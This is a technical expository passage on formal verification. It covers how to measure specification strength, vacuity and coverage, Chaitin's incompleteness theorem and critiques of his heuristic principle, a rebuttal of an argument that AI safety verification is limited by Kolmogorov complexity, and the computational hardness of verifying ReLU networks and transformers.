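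When two formulas have different invariants, the second number has only a heuristic justification and can put them in the wrong order. Consider a machine with two free signals, q and s, and a mode that is either 1 or 2. Formula A requires the machine always to be in mode 1. Formula B requires that the mode never changes and that, in mode 2, q is on infinitely often. A implies B and permits strictly fewer runs, so A is stronger. Both have a first number of 2/3. B's second number is 1/3 because its fairness condition excludes some runs in mode 2, while A's is 0 because it has no fairness condition. The measure therefore ranks B as stronger.

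The evaluation used assumptions that an existing method had generated for a protocol that lets several devices share a bus:

| Version | Pairs of formulas | Pairs that implication separates | Pairs that the measure separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two devices | 36 | 63.9% | 88.9% |
| Four devices | 136 | 69.1% | 79.4% |

These percentages measure how often each method finds a difference. They do not show that the extra rankings are useful to engineers, and the evaluation had no independent standard for judging usefulness.

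The measure saved time on the version with eight devices. Scoring all 158 formulas took 15 hours. In that time, the researchers could have checked only a small fraction of the 12,403 pairs of formulas for implication.

### Properties that hold for an irrelevant reason

Strength depends only on the specification and the set of possible behaviours, so a strong property can still be nearly worthless as a claim about a particular system. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, give the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant". They call it vacuous satisfaction when a system satisfies this property because nobody ever sends a request.

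The fire rule would hold vacuously in a building where the fire sensor is unplugged, since the controller would never read fire = 1. Altering the formula and checking it again can reveal such cases. In this building, "if there is a fire, stay closed" also holds, so the original result did not depend on the word "open". *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, by Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, describes this use of altered formulas to judge the quality of a specification.

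We can state the same problem in bits. Carnap and Bar-Hillel define the information that statement A adds to statement B as the bits in A and B together minus the bits in B. If we already know that the fire bit is always 0, the fire rule adds 0 bits.

Contradictory assumptions also make proofs vacuous. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A search function is specified to return a position strictly between two given positions. When a program calls it with positions 0 and 1, no such position exists, so the specification becomes contradictory. Dafny can then prove that a list containing only 42 and 43 also contains 45, and by default it gives no warning.

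### Coverage

Unlike vacuity checks, which alter the specification, coverage checks alter the system. If someone can change part of a system without violating any property, the specification does not cover that part.

For example, in the controller that the door's owners want, reversing the output on any of the four fire inputs breaks the fire rule, but reversing any of the other four outputs does not. The fire rule therefore covers half of the inputs, while the owners' complete table covers all of them.

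Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi apply this idea to circuits in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*. They either flip a signal in a single state or fix it at 0 or 1 everywhere, then check whether the circuit still meets its specification. They alter only signals that the circuit controls, because the environment can set the inputs to any value. Low coverage may mean that the specification is incomplete or that the circuit has redundant parts.

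They add that coverage has many reasonable definitions and that there need not be a best one. Some definitions give odd results. Chockler and colleagues criticise an earlier algorithm because it can give different coverage for two equivalent formulas and counts some states as covered even by a tautology.

Two rules can also have the same coverage but differ in strength. Consider the rule "in a fire, treat everyone the same, whatever the badge and alarm readings". For the owners' controller, reversing any one of the four fire outputs breaks this rule, so its coverage is the same as the fire rule's. But it permits 32 behaviours, while the fire rule permits 16. The 32 include those in which the door stays shut for everyone in every fire. The coverage check misses these because it changes only one output at a time.

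Tomb and Joshi use a method for ordinary software that takes less computation. They have the solver list the parts of a program that its proof used, rather than changing each part and repeating the proof. In one example, Dafny verifies that a binary search never reads outside its list. The proof does not use the lines that return the answer, so the search could return any number and still pass. It also does not use the requirement that the list be sorted, so that requirement makes the specification longer without helping the proof.

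The analysis produced 707 warnings on four collections of Dafny code, 537 of them about redundant assumptions or assertions. The most serious problem it found was a contradiction in the background axioms that Dafny adds to proofs, which Dafny's developers have since fixed. The method can miss gaps, because the solver's list may include parts that the proof didn't need.

### Whether every behaviour should count equally

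The fire rule fixes the output for four inputs. The rule "when there is no fire, open exactly when there is a valid badge and no alarm" fixes the output for the other four. Each rule carries 4 bits, but breaking the fire rule can kill people, while breaking the entry rule lets in a stranger or keeps out an employee.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel had a different objection to equal weights, which they found easy to calculate with but "unacceptable as a final method" for learning from experience. If all 256 door controllers are equally likely, a controller that gives the right output on seven inputs still has only a 50% chance of giving the right output on the eighth. In the census, equal weights give a 50% chance that the third person is a man, even after the first two are found to be men. Another set of weights they examine raises that chance to two thirds.

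One alternative is to weight each behaviour by how likely training is to produce it. If only one trained controller in 1,000 would obey the fire rule, the rule carries about 10 bits instead of 4. This number measures how surprising it would be for a trained controller to obey the rule by luck, so it depends on the training process as well as the specification.

Another option is to weight failures by the harm they do. Suppose the owners judge a wrong output in a fire to be 1,000 times as bad as any other wrong output. If the wrong outputs on all eight inputs add up to 4,004 units of harm, the fire rule prevents 4,000 of them and the entry rule prevents four. This measure is closer to what the owners care about, but the result depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,000. Someone has to choose it, and it may not match what the owners intend, just as the points in the boat race didn't.

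If there are finitely many behaviours and each has a positive weight, a rule always scores higher than any weaker rule it implies. Changing the weights can reorder two rules only when neither implies the other. In that case, a certificate for the higher-scoring rule doesn't cover the other, whatever the weights.

In an extended version of the lift example, an alarm brings the lift to a halt. Cavezza and colleagues compare two possible restrictions, that nobody ever presses button 1 and that the alarm never sounds. Their measure ranks the second as weaker, which makes it preferable in their setting. They find this intuitive because the second excludes only runs that end with the lift stopped, while the first excludes ordinary trips to the first floor. But if engineers prove a controller correct only on the assumption that the alarm never sounds, the proof guarantees nothing about what the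 lift does in an emergency.

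## Whether the size of a set of axioms limits what it can prove

A proof that a controller obeys a rule starts from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. These include general facts of logic and arithmetic, and often assumptions about the system. If the number of bits in the axioms limited what could be proved from them, engineers could tell in advance that some certificates were impossible. In 1974 the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published a theorem that sets such a limit for one type of statement. He also suggested a much broader principle, which turned out to be false for the measure of size he had in mind.

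### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, as long as a program can list the axioms. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, found examples that concern Kolmogorov complexity, the length K(x) of the shortest program that prints a string x. He proved that there is a constant c such that n bits of axioms can never prove that a particular string has complexity above n + c. The constant depends on the programming language but not on the axioms. The theorem assumes that the axioms prove no false statements about complexity.

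The proof resembles the argument that no program can compute K. Suppose the axioms and rules of inference take up 5,000 bits, and the code for searching through proofs takes up another 5,000.

1. Write a program that generates all possible proofs in order of length and checks each one.
2. Make it stop at the first proof of a statement of the form "K(x) > 10,014", where x is a specific string, and print x.
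3. Add up the program's length. The axioms and search code take 10,000 bits and the number 10,014 takes 14, so the total is 10,014 bits.
4. Suppose such a proof exists. The program then finds one and prints its x, so K(x) is at most 10,014. But the axioms have just proved that K(x) is more than 10,014, and they prove only true statements of this kind. This is a contradiction, so no such proof exists.

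The same argument works for any higher threshold. Chaitin's version avoids using the few bits needed to write the threshold by having the program refer to its own length.

The unprovable statements are extremely common. Fewer than one in 2⁹⁹⁸⁴ of 20,000-bit strings have a complexity of 10,014 or less. For all the others, "K(x) > 10,014" is true, but these axioms can't prove it for any of them. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) adds that the axioms need only be consistent for such a limit to exist, if they include a little arithmetic. A program can calculate a suitable limit from the axioms, but no program can name, for every such set of axioms, a string for which the unprovable statement is true.

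For this type of statement, the number of bits in the axioms does matter. Chaitin also proved that about n bits are enough to find every string with complexity up to n. The only axiom needed gives the number h of programs of at most n bits that eventually halt. Someone who knows h can run all these programs side by side until h of them have halted, and then knows that the rest never will. Their outputs are exactly the strings with complexity up to n. Writing h takes only about n bits, although the proofs are enormously long.

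### The heuristic principle

Chaitin thought something similar might hold much more widely. In the 1974 paper he wrote that, in some circumstances, axioms with fewer than t bits of information cannot yield theorems with t bits. Chaitin (1982), in *Gödel's Theorem and Information*, argued more generally that a theorem cannot follow from axioms that contain less information than it does. He wanted to be able to say that nobody can derive "a twenty-pound theorem" from ten pounds of axioms.

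Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, states the principle for any way W of assigning weights to theories and sentences. A theory here is any set of axioms. For every theory T and sentence ψ,

if W(ψ) > W(T), then T does not prove ψ.

The principle, if true, would be very useful for certification, because an engineer could compare W for a verifier's axioms with W for the property to be checked, and not attempt a proof if the property's was higher. But Chaitin's theorem covers only statements that a particular string has high complexity, while the principle covers every statement. Whether the principle is true depends on what W measures. Chaitin chose Kolmogorov complexity.

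### Light axioms with heavy theorems

The philosopher Don Fallis pointed out in 1996 that the principle fails for Kolmogorov complexity. A theory has infinitely many theorems, but only finitely many sentences have a complexity below any given number, so every theory proves infinitely many theorems more complex than its axioms.

For example, take the axiom "every number equals itself". If n is a number with a million random digits, the theorem "n = n" almost certainly has a complexity of more than 3 million bits, since a program that prints it has to produce all the digits, but the proof takes only one step. Chaitin himself had noticed this problem in 1992, with the example "n + 1 = 1 + n".

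Complex axioms can also prove very little. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, imagines a theory whose axioms are a long list of equations such as "n = n" for complicated numbers. These axioms are extremely complex, but they all follow from "every number equals itself". As an example from real mathematics, he notes that the axioms of primitive recursive arithmetic, a restricted theory of finite calculations, appear to be more complex than those of standard set theory, which proves far more.

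According to Raatikainen, the principle confuses the complexity of the axioms as a text with the complexity that a theorem attributes to some object. Chaitin's theorem compares these two quantities. The broader principle has to compare the complexity of the axioms with that of the theorem's own text, and "n = n" is a counterexample.

In a 1992 reply that Salehi quotes, Chaitin restated the principle: axioms of complexity N can't prove that a specific object has complexity substantially greater than N. He called this form "totally unobjectionable", and it is, but Salehi notes that it only repeats the incompleteness theorem. It can't rule out a proof that a door opens in a fire, because that claim isn't about complexity.

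### What the limiting constant depends on

By Chaitin's theorem, every theory has a lowest limit c such that it can't prove K(x) > c for any x. The logician Michiel van Lambalgen called this limit the characteristic constant and argued in 1989 that it does not reflect the information in the axioms. Infinitely many theories of increasing strength between Peano arithmetic (the standard theory of whole numbers) and set theory have the same constant, so the constant doesn't measure how powerful a theory is.

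Raatikainen showed how much the constant depends on the coding of programs. He numbers all programs and takes the complexity of a string to be the number of the first program that prints it. He then renumbers them so that program 0 searches a given theory for a proof that some string has complexity above 0, and prints the first such string it finds. If it found a proof, the string it printed would have complexity 0, and the theory would have proved something false. So a theory that proves only truths contains no such proof, and its constant is 0. If the given theory is set theory, every weaker theory also has the constant 0.

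A different numbering of the programs can make the constant as large as anyone likes. For example, program 1 could print the theory's axioms, programs 2 to 1,000,000,000 could obviously do nothing, and the next program could print "1". The theory can prove this, so it also proves that the string "1" has a complexity of more than a billion, although the complexity of its own axioms is only 1.

Neither example contradicts Chaitin's theorem, because its constant c can differ from one language to another. Raatikainen grants that both numberings are bizarre. They use the same kind of trick as the altered programming language in which "0" prints the Model Spec, and fixing an ordinary language in advance avoids them.

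His other arguments also work for ordinary languages. In any coding, the constant comes from the first non-halting program that the theory can't prove never halts. Since the theory can't rule out that this program prints x, it can't prove that x's complexity is higher than the program's number. So the constant depends on whether the theory can prove that one particular program never halts, whatever else it can prove.

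We can therefore raise a theory's constant without making the theory much more useful. Robinson arithmetic is a very weak theory of addition and multiplication, while second-order arithmetic is strong enough for all ordinary mathematics. If second-order arithmetic has the higher constant, we can add to Robinson arithmetic a finite list of true statements that certain programs never halt, including the first such statement that second-order arithmetic cannot prove. The extended theory then has the higher constant but still proves hardly any mathematics.

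Axioms can also grow more complex without changing the constant. Adding complicated definitions to a theory lengthens its axioms but doesn't allow new facts to be proved in the original vocabulary. In a fixed language, the number of bits in the axioms therefore sets an upper bound on the constant but doesn't determine it.

The constant has some relation to strength. *Kolmogorov complexity and characteristic constants of formal theories of arithmetic* (2011) shows that, for two theories S and T, some choice of universal computer gives T a higher constant than S exactly when T proves a universal statement that S can't prove. A universal statement is a claim that every case passes a mechanical check, such as "this program never halts". But the choice of computer depends on the two theories, so the result does not give a single scale for comparing all theories.

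### Subtracting the length

"n = n" is complex only because n is long, so one possible repair is to subtract the length. In 2005, Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, defined the delta-complexity of a sentence x as

δ(x) = K(x) − length of x,

for a version of K in which each program has to mark its own end. As n gets longer, the complexity of "n + 1 = 1 + n" grows without limit, but its delta-complexity does not. They proved that for any sound theory that includes arithmetic there is a number N such that no theorem has a delta-complexity above N. They concluded that every sentence above N is unprovable, and presented this as a proof of Chaitin's principle.

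However, the proof hardly uses the theory. It relies on the fact that a program can print a theorem by containing a copy of it plus a fixed amount of code, so K(x) is at most the length of x plus a constant. Grenet (2009), in *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems*, corrected some details and observed that this limit holds for all grammatical formulas, including false and unprovable ones. If N is at least as large as this limit, no sentences are above it, so the result doesn't identify any unprovable sentence. Calude and Jürgensen had named Chaitin's statements "K(x) > n", for large n, as examples of sentences above N, but the limit applies to those as well because they are grammatical formulas.

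Salehi used tautologies to find a different problem. Calude and Jürgensen believed that sentences can have arbitrarily high delta-complexity. If S is a very heavy sentence, then "if 0 = 1, then S" is also very heavy, because it is only a few symbols longer than S and about as hard to print. But every theory proves this new sentence, whatever S is, because its condition is false. The weight of theorems would therefore have no limit if arbitrarily heavy sentences existed, but Grenet's observation shows that they don't.

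Even without heavy sentences, delta-complexity fails as a weight for comparing axioms with theorems. Suppose the only axiom is "0 = 0 and 0 = 0 and 0 = 0 …", with "0 = 0" repeated a million times. The axiom is millions of symbols long, but a short program prints it, so its delta-complexity is a huge negative number. The theorem "0 = 0" is only three symbols long, so its delta-complexity is at least −3 if we measure length in symbols. The theorem is therefore far heavier than the axiom that proves it.

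### Weights that satisfy the principle

Some weights do obey the principle. The simplest gives every theory the same weight, so no theorem is heavier than the axioms. Salehi gives more useful examples. One starts from a finite list of small mathematical structures and defines a theory's weight as the number of those structures in which it is false. If a theory T proves a statement ψ, then ψ is true wherever T is true, so ψ can't be false in more structures than T is.

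The bits that measure a door rule's strength are also such a weight, so a rule with more bits than the fire rule can't follow from it. But a rule with fewer bits doesn't have to follow from it, as the rule about strangers showed. Every single-number weight has this limitation, because any two numbers can be put in order, but some pairs of theories don't imply each other in either direction.

These weights also give many different theories the same value. Salehi therefore adds a second requirement, that two theories have equal weights only if they are equivalent.

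One of his weights meets both requirements. If the sentences of the language are listed as ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃ and so on, a theory's weight is the binary fraction whose nth digit is 1 if the theory proves ψₙ and 0 if it does not. A theory that proves the first, third and fourth sentences but not the second has a weight that begins 0.1011. If T proves everything that U does, T's weight has a 1 wherever U's does, so it is at least as high. Two theories that prove different sentences have weights that differ in some digit.

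Finding the weight requires knowing what the theory proves, which is what the weight was supposed to reveal. Salehi shows that no other choice avoids this problem in first-order logic, the usual language of mathematics, because no program can compute a weight that meets both requirements. A sentence is logically true exactly when its negation is equivalent to a contradiction, so a program that computed such a weight could test for logical truth by comparing the weight of the negation with the weight of a contradiction. But no program can decide which sentences are logically true.

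For simpler logics, such as the one for the door rules, programs can compute these weights for finite sets of axioms. Salehi knows of no proof that used a weight meeting both requirements to show that a statement is unprovable. Mathematicians usually show this by finding a structure in which the axioms are true and the statement is false. For example, they used other geometries to show that Euclid's parallel postulate doesn't follow from his other axioms.

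### Axioms from coin tosses

If adding bits to a set of axioms made it more powerful, one could easily strengthen it by tossing a coin a million times, calling the result x, and adding the axiom "K(x) ≥ 999,000". The new axiom is false with a probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and by Chaitin's theorem it is far beyond what ordinary axioms can prove. The computer scientist Richard Lipton asked in *Random Axioms and Gödel Incompleteness* (2011) whether adding random axioms to Peano arithmetic makes sense.

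*Are Random Axioms Useful?* (Shen, 2011) concludes that the method is safe but doesn't prove anything interesting. Suppose a statement F follows from the new axiom for more than one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the possible strings. Peano arithmetic proves that the axiom is false for fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, so it also proves that the axiom is true for at least one of the strings that lead to F. F follows whichever string that is, so Peano arithmetic proves F without any coin tosses. If Peano arithmetic can't prove F by itself, the coin tosses therefore have at most one chance in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of helping.

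*The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) extends this to proofs that add random axioms repeatedly. The new axioms add about a million bits to the theory and prove some new statements, including themselves, but they give almost no chance of proving a statement that someone chose in advance.

Random axioms may still make proofs shorter. The argument that removes the coin tosses needs a separate case for each string that leads to F, and there can be more than 2⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that if the random axioms could always be removed with only a moderate (polynomial) increase in proof length, the complexity classes NP and PSPACE would be equal, which most researchers believe is false. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs, and PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with a moderate amount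 of memory.

Well-chosen axioms about complexity can prove far more than random ones. Bienvenu and colleagues show that adding all true statements of the form "K(x) > n" to Peano arithmetic makes it possible to prove every true universal statement. Adding one such statement for each length is enough, provided it is about the right string. But adding such statements for most strings of every length can still leave a weak theory. So two axioms of equal length that attribute equally high complexity to their strings can still differ greatly in what they prove.

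Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, uses the work of Bienvenu and colleagues to attempt a new defense of Chaitin's view. Porter finds this approach more promising than earlier ones but concludes that it also fails, and suggests reading the theorem as a result about randomness instead. If we define a random string strictly enough, as one that no short program can print, we can no longer certify that a string is random.

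### Hasan's argument about AI policies

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, applies Chaitin's reasoning to AI systems. He encodes each interaction as a string containing the input, the system's output and a formal policy. The verifier is a fixed, sound formal theory that certifies an interaction by proving that the output satisfies the policy for that input. Hasan concludes that no such verifier can certify all compliant interactions whose strings exceed a certain Kolmogorov complexity, however much computing power it has.

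He first assumes that compliant interactions are common, meaning that for infinitely many lengths m, at least a fixed fraction of all m-bit strings comply. This assumption is reasonable for many policies. A rule about braking, for example, allows endless combinations of traffic, weather and camera images. There are too few short programs to generate all of these compliant strings, so some compliant interactions have very high complexity.

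His main theorem is that for all sufficiently large n, the verifier can't prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

This is correct, but it doesn't depend on the policy. Any proof that x complies with the policy and that K(x) > n would also prove K(x) > n, which Chaitin's theorem rules out. The result would be the same if we replaced "x complies with the policy" with "x equals x".

Hasan then wrongly infers that some complex interactions are compliant but the verifier can't prove P(x) for them. To certify an interaction, the verifier has to prove only that the interaction complies, not that it is complex. The inference has the same flaw as the heuristic principle, since a statement about a very complex object can have a very easy proof.

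Hasan mentions minimum stopping distances as an example of a policy, and a simple version shows the problem. Suppose a car can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. Ignoring reaction time, it needs v²/10 metres to stop from v metres per second. The policy requires the car to brake if the gap ahead is shorter than this. At 20 metres per second with a gap of 50 metres, the car complies without braking, because it needs only 400/10 = 40 metres to stop.

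If the input also contains a camera image with 10 million bits of noise, the complexity of the interaction rises to about 10 million bits, far above the limit for a small set of axioms. The proof of compliance still has to include the image, because it is part of x, but the reasoning is the same: read the speed and the gap, square 20, divide by 10 and compare the result with 50.

The same would be true if the complexity were in the speed, which the rule uses, instead of in the irrelevant image. Squaring a speed with a million random decimal places would take longer, but the calculation would still end, and each step would follow from the ordinary rules of arithmetic.

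The same holds for every decidable policy, meaning one for which some program always finishes and correctly determines whether an interaction complies. Even weak theories of arithmetic can prove the result of any calculation that finishes, by following its steps. If such a theory uses this program to define the policy, it proves P(x) for every compliant x. One fixed verifier can therefore certify compliant interactions of unlimited complexity. It can't prove how complex most of them are, but a passenger doesn't need to know that.

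Hasan's proposed solution also conflicts with his conclusion. He recommends attaching to each output a proof π that P(x) is true, so that the verifier only has to check π. But he defines certification as the existence of such a proof in the verifier's theory, so an output that can't be certified has no such proof to attach. Attaching proofs can still be a good idea because checking a proof is often much easier than finding one, as in the method of Amit and colleagues, but that reason is unrelated to Kolmogorov complexity.

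### Policies that the limit does affect

Chaitin's theorem does restrict verification when the policy is about complexity. Suppose the building's owners require every badge code to have a Kolmogorov complexity above 20,000 bits, so that no short program can print it. Nearly all random codes of 30,000 bits comply, but the 5,000 bits of axioms and rules in the earlier example can't prove that any particular code x does, because that requires proving K(x) > 20,000. The owners could instead certify the method of producing codes, since it is easy to prove that 30,000 fair coin tosses give a code that breaks the rule with a probability below 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁸.

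The size of a set of axioms also limits what it can prove about policies that cover unlimited time, such as "this controller never shuts down". Chaitin proved that, for some constant c, if n bits of axioms prove only truths about halting, then there is a program at most n + c bits long that never halts, but the axioms can't prove this. Covering all programs up to a given size may therefore require more bits of axioms.

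A program's complexity does not determine whether a verifier can certify it. For example, a two-line program that loops forever becomes extremely complex if a million random characters are added after the loop, but the proof that it never halts still takes only a few lines.

Real controllers also have finite memory. Without outside input, such a controller must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. With outside input, there are still only finitely many combinations of state and input to check. A program can therefore decide in principle whether the controller might ever shut down, and a suitable theory can prove the answer. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional bit of memory, so the search can be far too long to carry out even when the axioms are strong enough.

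## The worst-case cost of checking a neural network against a formal property

A neural network computes its outputs by ordinary arithmetic, so even weak axioms are enough to prove what it does on any one input. Verifying a property such as "the door opens whenever there is a fire" is harder because the property covers many inputs, and a verifier has to either find one that violates it or prove that none does.

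### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no checker can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, if some programs have that property and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

The proof shows that a verifier could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a program could determine, for every door controller, whether it opens the door in a fire. For any other program M, we can write a controller that first runs M and then does what the owners want. This controller opens the door in a fire if M halts, but keeps it shut if M runs forever. The verifier's answer would reveal whether M halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every M.

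This argument applies only to controllers that may run forever. A feed-forward network, in which data passes once through a fixed series of layers, always finishes after a fixed number of steps, so the theorem doesn't apply to a network with finitely many inputs.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. It does not make any particular program unverifiable, and a proof about one program may be easy even if no method can handle every program in its class.

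### Trying every input

Checking the door controller takes eight runs, but each additional input bit doubles the number of runs. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers as input. If each has 32 bits, there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. A computer that tried a billion billion of them per second would need more than 10²² years to check them all.

The worst case is even harder for language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a sound verifier with access only to a model's outputs may have to query every prompt. If it skips one, it can't distinguish a model that always satisfies the property from one that violates it only on that prompt. A verifier that reads the parameters can sometimes prove that a property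 holds for a huge set of inputs in one step.

### Why ReLU networks are hard to check

Most verification research concerns networks built from ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0.

Bollig gives a network with three such units that computes the larger of two numbers exactly:

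max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

A second network has the same shape but less tidy weights. For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), it outputs 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, so it also seems to compute the maximum, with small errors. But for (0, −100) it outputs 99.98, when the maximum is 0. With patience, a person could work out why by reading the weights, but larger networks have millions of them.

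Finding a counterexample would be easy if the verifier were given the pattern of which units are on (positive) and which are off (zero) at that counterexample. With the pattern fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find the counterexample efficiently. The pattern is therefore a short proof that a counterexample exists, which puts the problem in NP. In the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. In 2021, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

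The hardness proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. A simple version of the reduction turns the formula into a network:

1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The value of "not c" is 1 − c.
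2. For each clause, add the unit ReLU(1 − the sum of its three terms). For "a or b or not c", this is ReLU(c − a − b). Its value is 1 if all three terms are false and 0 if at least one is true.
3. For each variable x, add the penalty ½ − ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(½ − x). It is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and positive in between.
4. Let the output y be the sum of all the clause units and penalties.

If some assignment makes every clause true, y is 0 for that assignment. Otherwise y is at least 1 everywhere. Rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment, and since no assignment makes every clause true, some clause now has three false terms. Before rounding, these terms added up to some amount s. The penalties for the same three variables also add up to s, and the clause's unit is at least 1 − s, so y is at least 1.

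The property "y is at least ½ for every input" therefore holds exactly when the formula has no solution. A verifier that could quickly settle this property for every network could quickly solve every 3-SAT problem, which is impossible if P ≠ NP. (P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps for an input of size n.)

The property y ≥ ½ has only three nodes, as many as the fire rule, and it is the same for every formula, so all the difficulty comes from the network. A list of a million labelled examples is a very long specification, but checking it takes only one run of the network per example. An engineer therefore can't tell from the length of a specification how much computation it will take to check.

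NP-completeness guarantees a short proof only when the property is false. That proof is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network. Nobody knows whether a true property always has a short proof.

### Bounds and splitting

Verifiers try to avoid the worst case by dealing with many inputs together. The function

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from −1 to 2,

is small enough to follow by hand. It is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, and then stays there, so its true range is 0 to 1.

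The method that needs the least computation tracks only the range of each quantity. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so subtracting the ranges gives −1 to 2. This range is correct but too wide. Reaching 2 would require the first unit to be 2 while the second is 0, but the first unit is 2 only when x = 2, and then the second is 1.

Linear bounds keep track of this connection. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe how a method called CROWN encloses each uncertain unit between two straight lines. If z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l). It is also at least λz for any λ between 0 and 1. A refinement, α-CROWN, searches for the values of λ that give the tightest result. In the example, the best choices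 are:

- ReLU(x) ≤ ⅔(x + 1) and ReLU(x − 1) ≥ ⅔(x − 1), so f(x) ≤ 4/3;
- ReLU(x) ≥ ⅓x and ReLU(x − 1) ≤ ⅓(x + 1), so f(x) ≥ −1/3.

These bounds prove that f(x) never exceeds 1.5, which the ranges alone couldn't prove, but not that f(x) never exceeds 1.2, although that is also true.

To get an exact answer, a verifier can split the problem according to whether each unit is on or off:

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | f(x) |
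|---|---|---|---|
| x from −1 to 0 | off | off | 0 |
| x from 0 to 1 | on | off | x |
| x from 1 to 2 | on | on | x − (x − 1) = 1 |

The fourth combination would require x to be both below 0 and above 1, so it can't occur. The three cases together give the true range, 0 to 1. Finding this range requires the linear expressions, because a method that tracked only ranges would subtract the range 0 to 1 from the range 1 to 2 in the last row and get 0 to 2.

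The verifier can save work by combining splitting with linear bounds. It can split only on the first unit. For x ≥ 0, that unit equals x and the second lies between x − 1 and x/2, so f(x) is at most x − (x − 1) = 1 and at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative. For x < 0, both units are off, so f(x) = 0. The verifier therefore doesn't need to split on the second unit.

This combination is called branch and bound, and given enough time it always determines whether the property holds. With n uncertain units, there are up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, so it has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns. Reluplex could still finish on most of the networks, because it split a unit only when it had to.

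Loose bounds force more splits, and bounds get looser as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the effect of depth on networks that recognise handwritten digits, using a version of CROWN with plain ranges for some intermediate steps. With two layers, the results agreed almost perfectly with ordinary CROWN. With four layers, the lower bounds were off by up to 5.64, and with six, by up to 792. These bounds were still sound, but a lower bound that is hundreds too low rarely proves anything useful.

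### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers at VNN-COMP, an annual competition with a shared format for networks and properties. α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN with branch and bound, won every year from 2021 to 2024, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin. It runs on graphics processors and can compute bounds for up to hundreds of thousands of branches at once. NeuralSAT saves effort by recording combinations of units that turned out to be impossible, so it can skip every later branch containing them.

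The property researchers study most is local robustness. A network is locally robust at a picture it classifies correctly if it gives the same answer for every picture in which each pixel differs from the original by at most a small amount ε. This property can be specified without defining a class such as "dog", but each certificate covers only pictures within ε of the original.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin used two processors to complete such a proof for the large version of a ResNet from the 2024 competition, a deep image classifier that sorts small photographs into 100 categories. To measure memory use, they also computed bounds for a network with more than a billion weights but only one hidden layer. This took 26.8 gigabytes on one processor, or 13.5 gigabytes on each of two.

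The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A wide network with one layer can be easier than a much smaller deep one, and a network with few uncertain units can be easier than either. During branch and bound, most of the memory stored the adjustable slopes λ for each unit rather than the weights.

### Transformers

Language models are transformers, which read sequences and use a mechanism called attention to pass information between positions. In theory the sequences can have any length, so there are infinitely many possible inputs. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies unique-hard-attention transformers, a simplified kind in which each attention step looks up exactly one position instead of averaging over many.

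Many verification questions amount to deciding whether a transformer accepts any input at all. For example, if a transformer accepts exactly the sequences of sensor readings on which a controller fails, the controller is safe when the transformer accepts nothing.

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. It is therefore intractable, because exponential memory provably solves problems that polynomial memory can't. An NP-hardness result would imply intractability only if P ≠ NP.

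The worst case is hard because a small transformer can describe an extremely long computation. Suppose its input is a sequence of numbered cells, such as 0000a#0001b#0010a#, and so on up to 1111. At each #, the transformer can use attention to look up the previous # and check that the number has increased by one. With n-bit numbers, a transformer of moderate size can therefore enforce a row of 2ⁿ cells. For each cell, it can also look up the most recent cell with the same number, which is directly above it in the previous row, and check that each row follows from the one before by one step of a computation.

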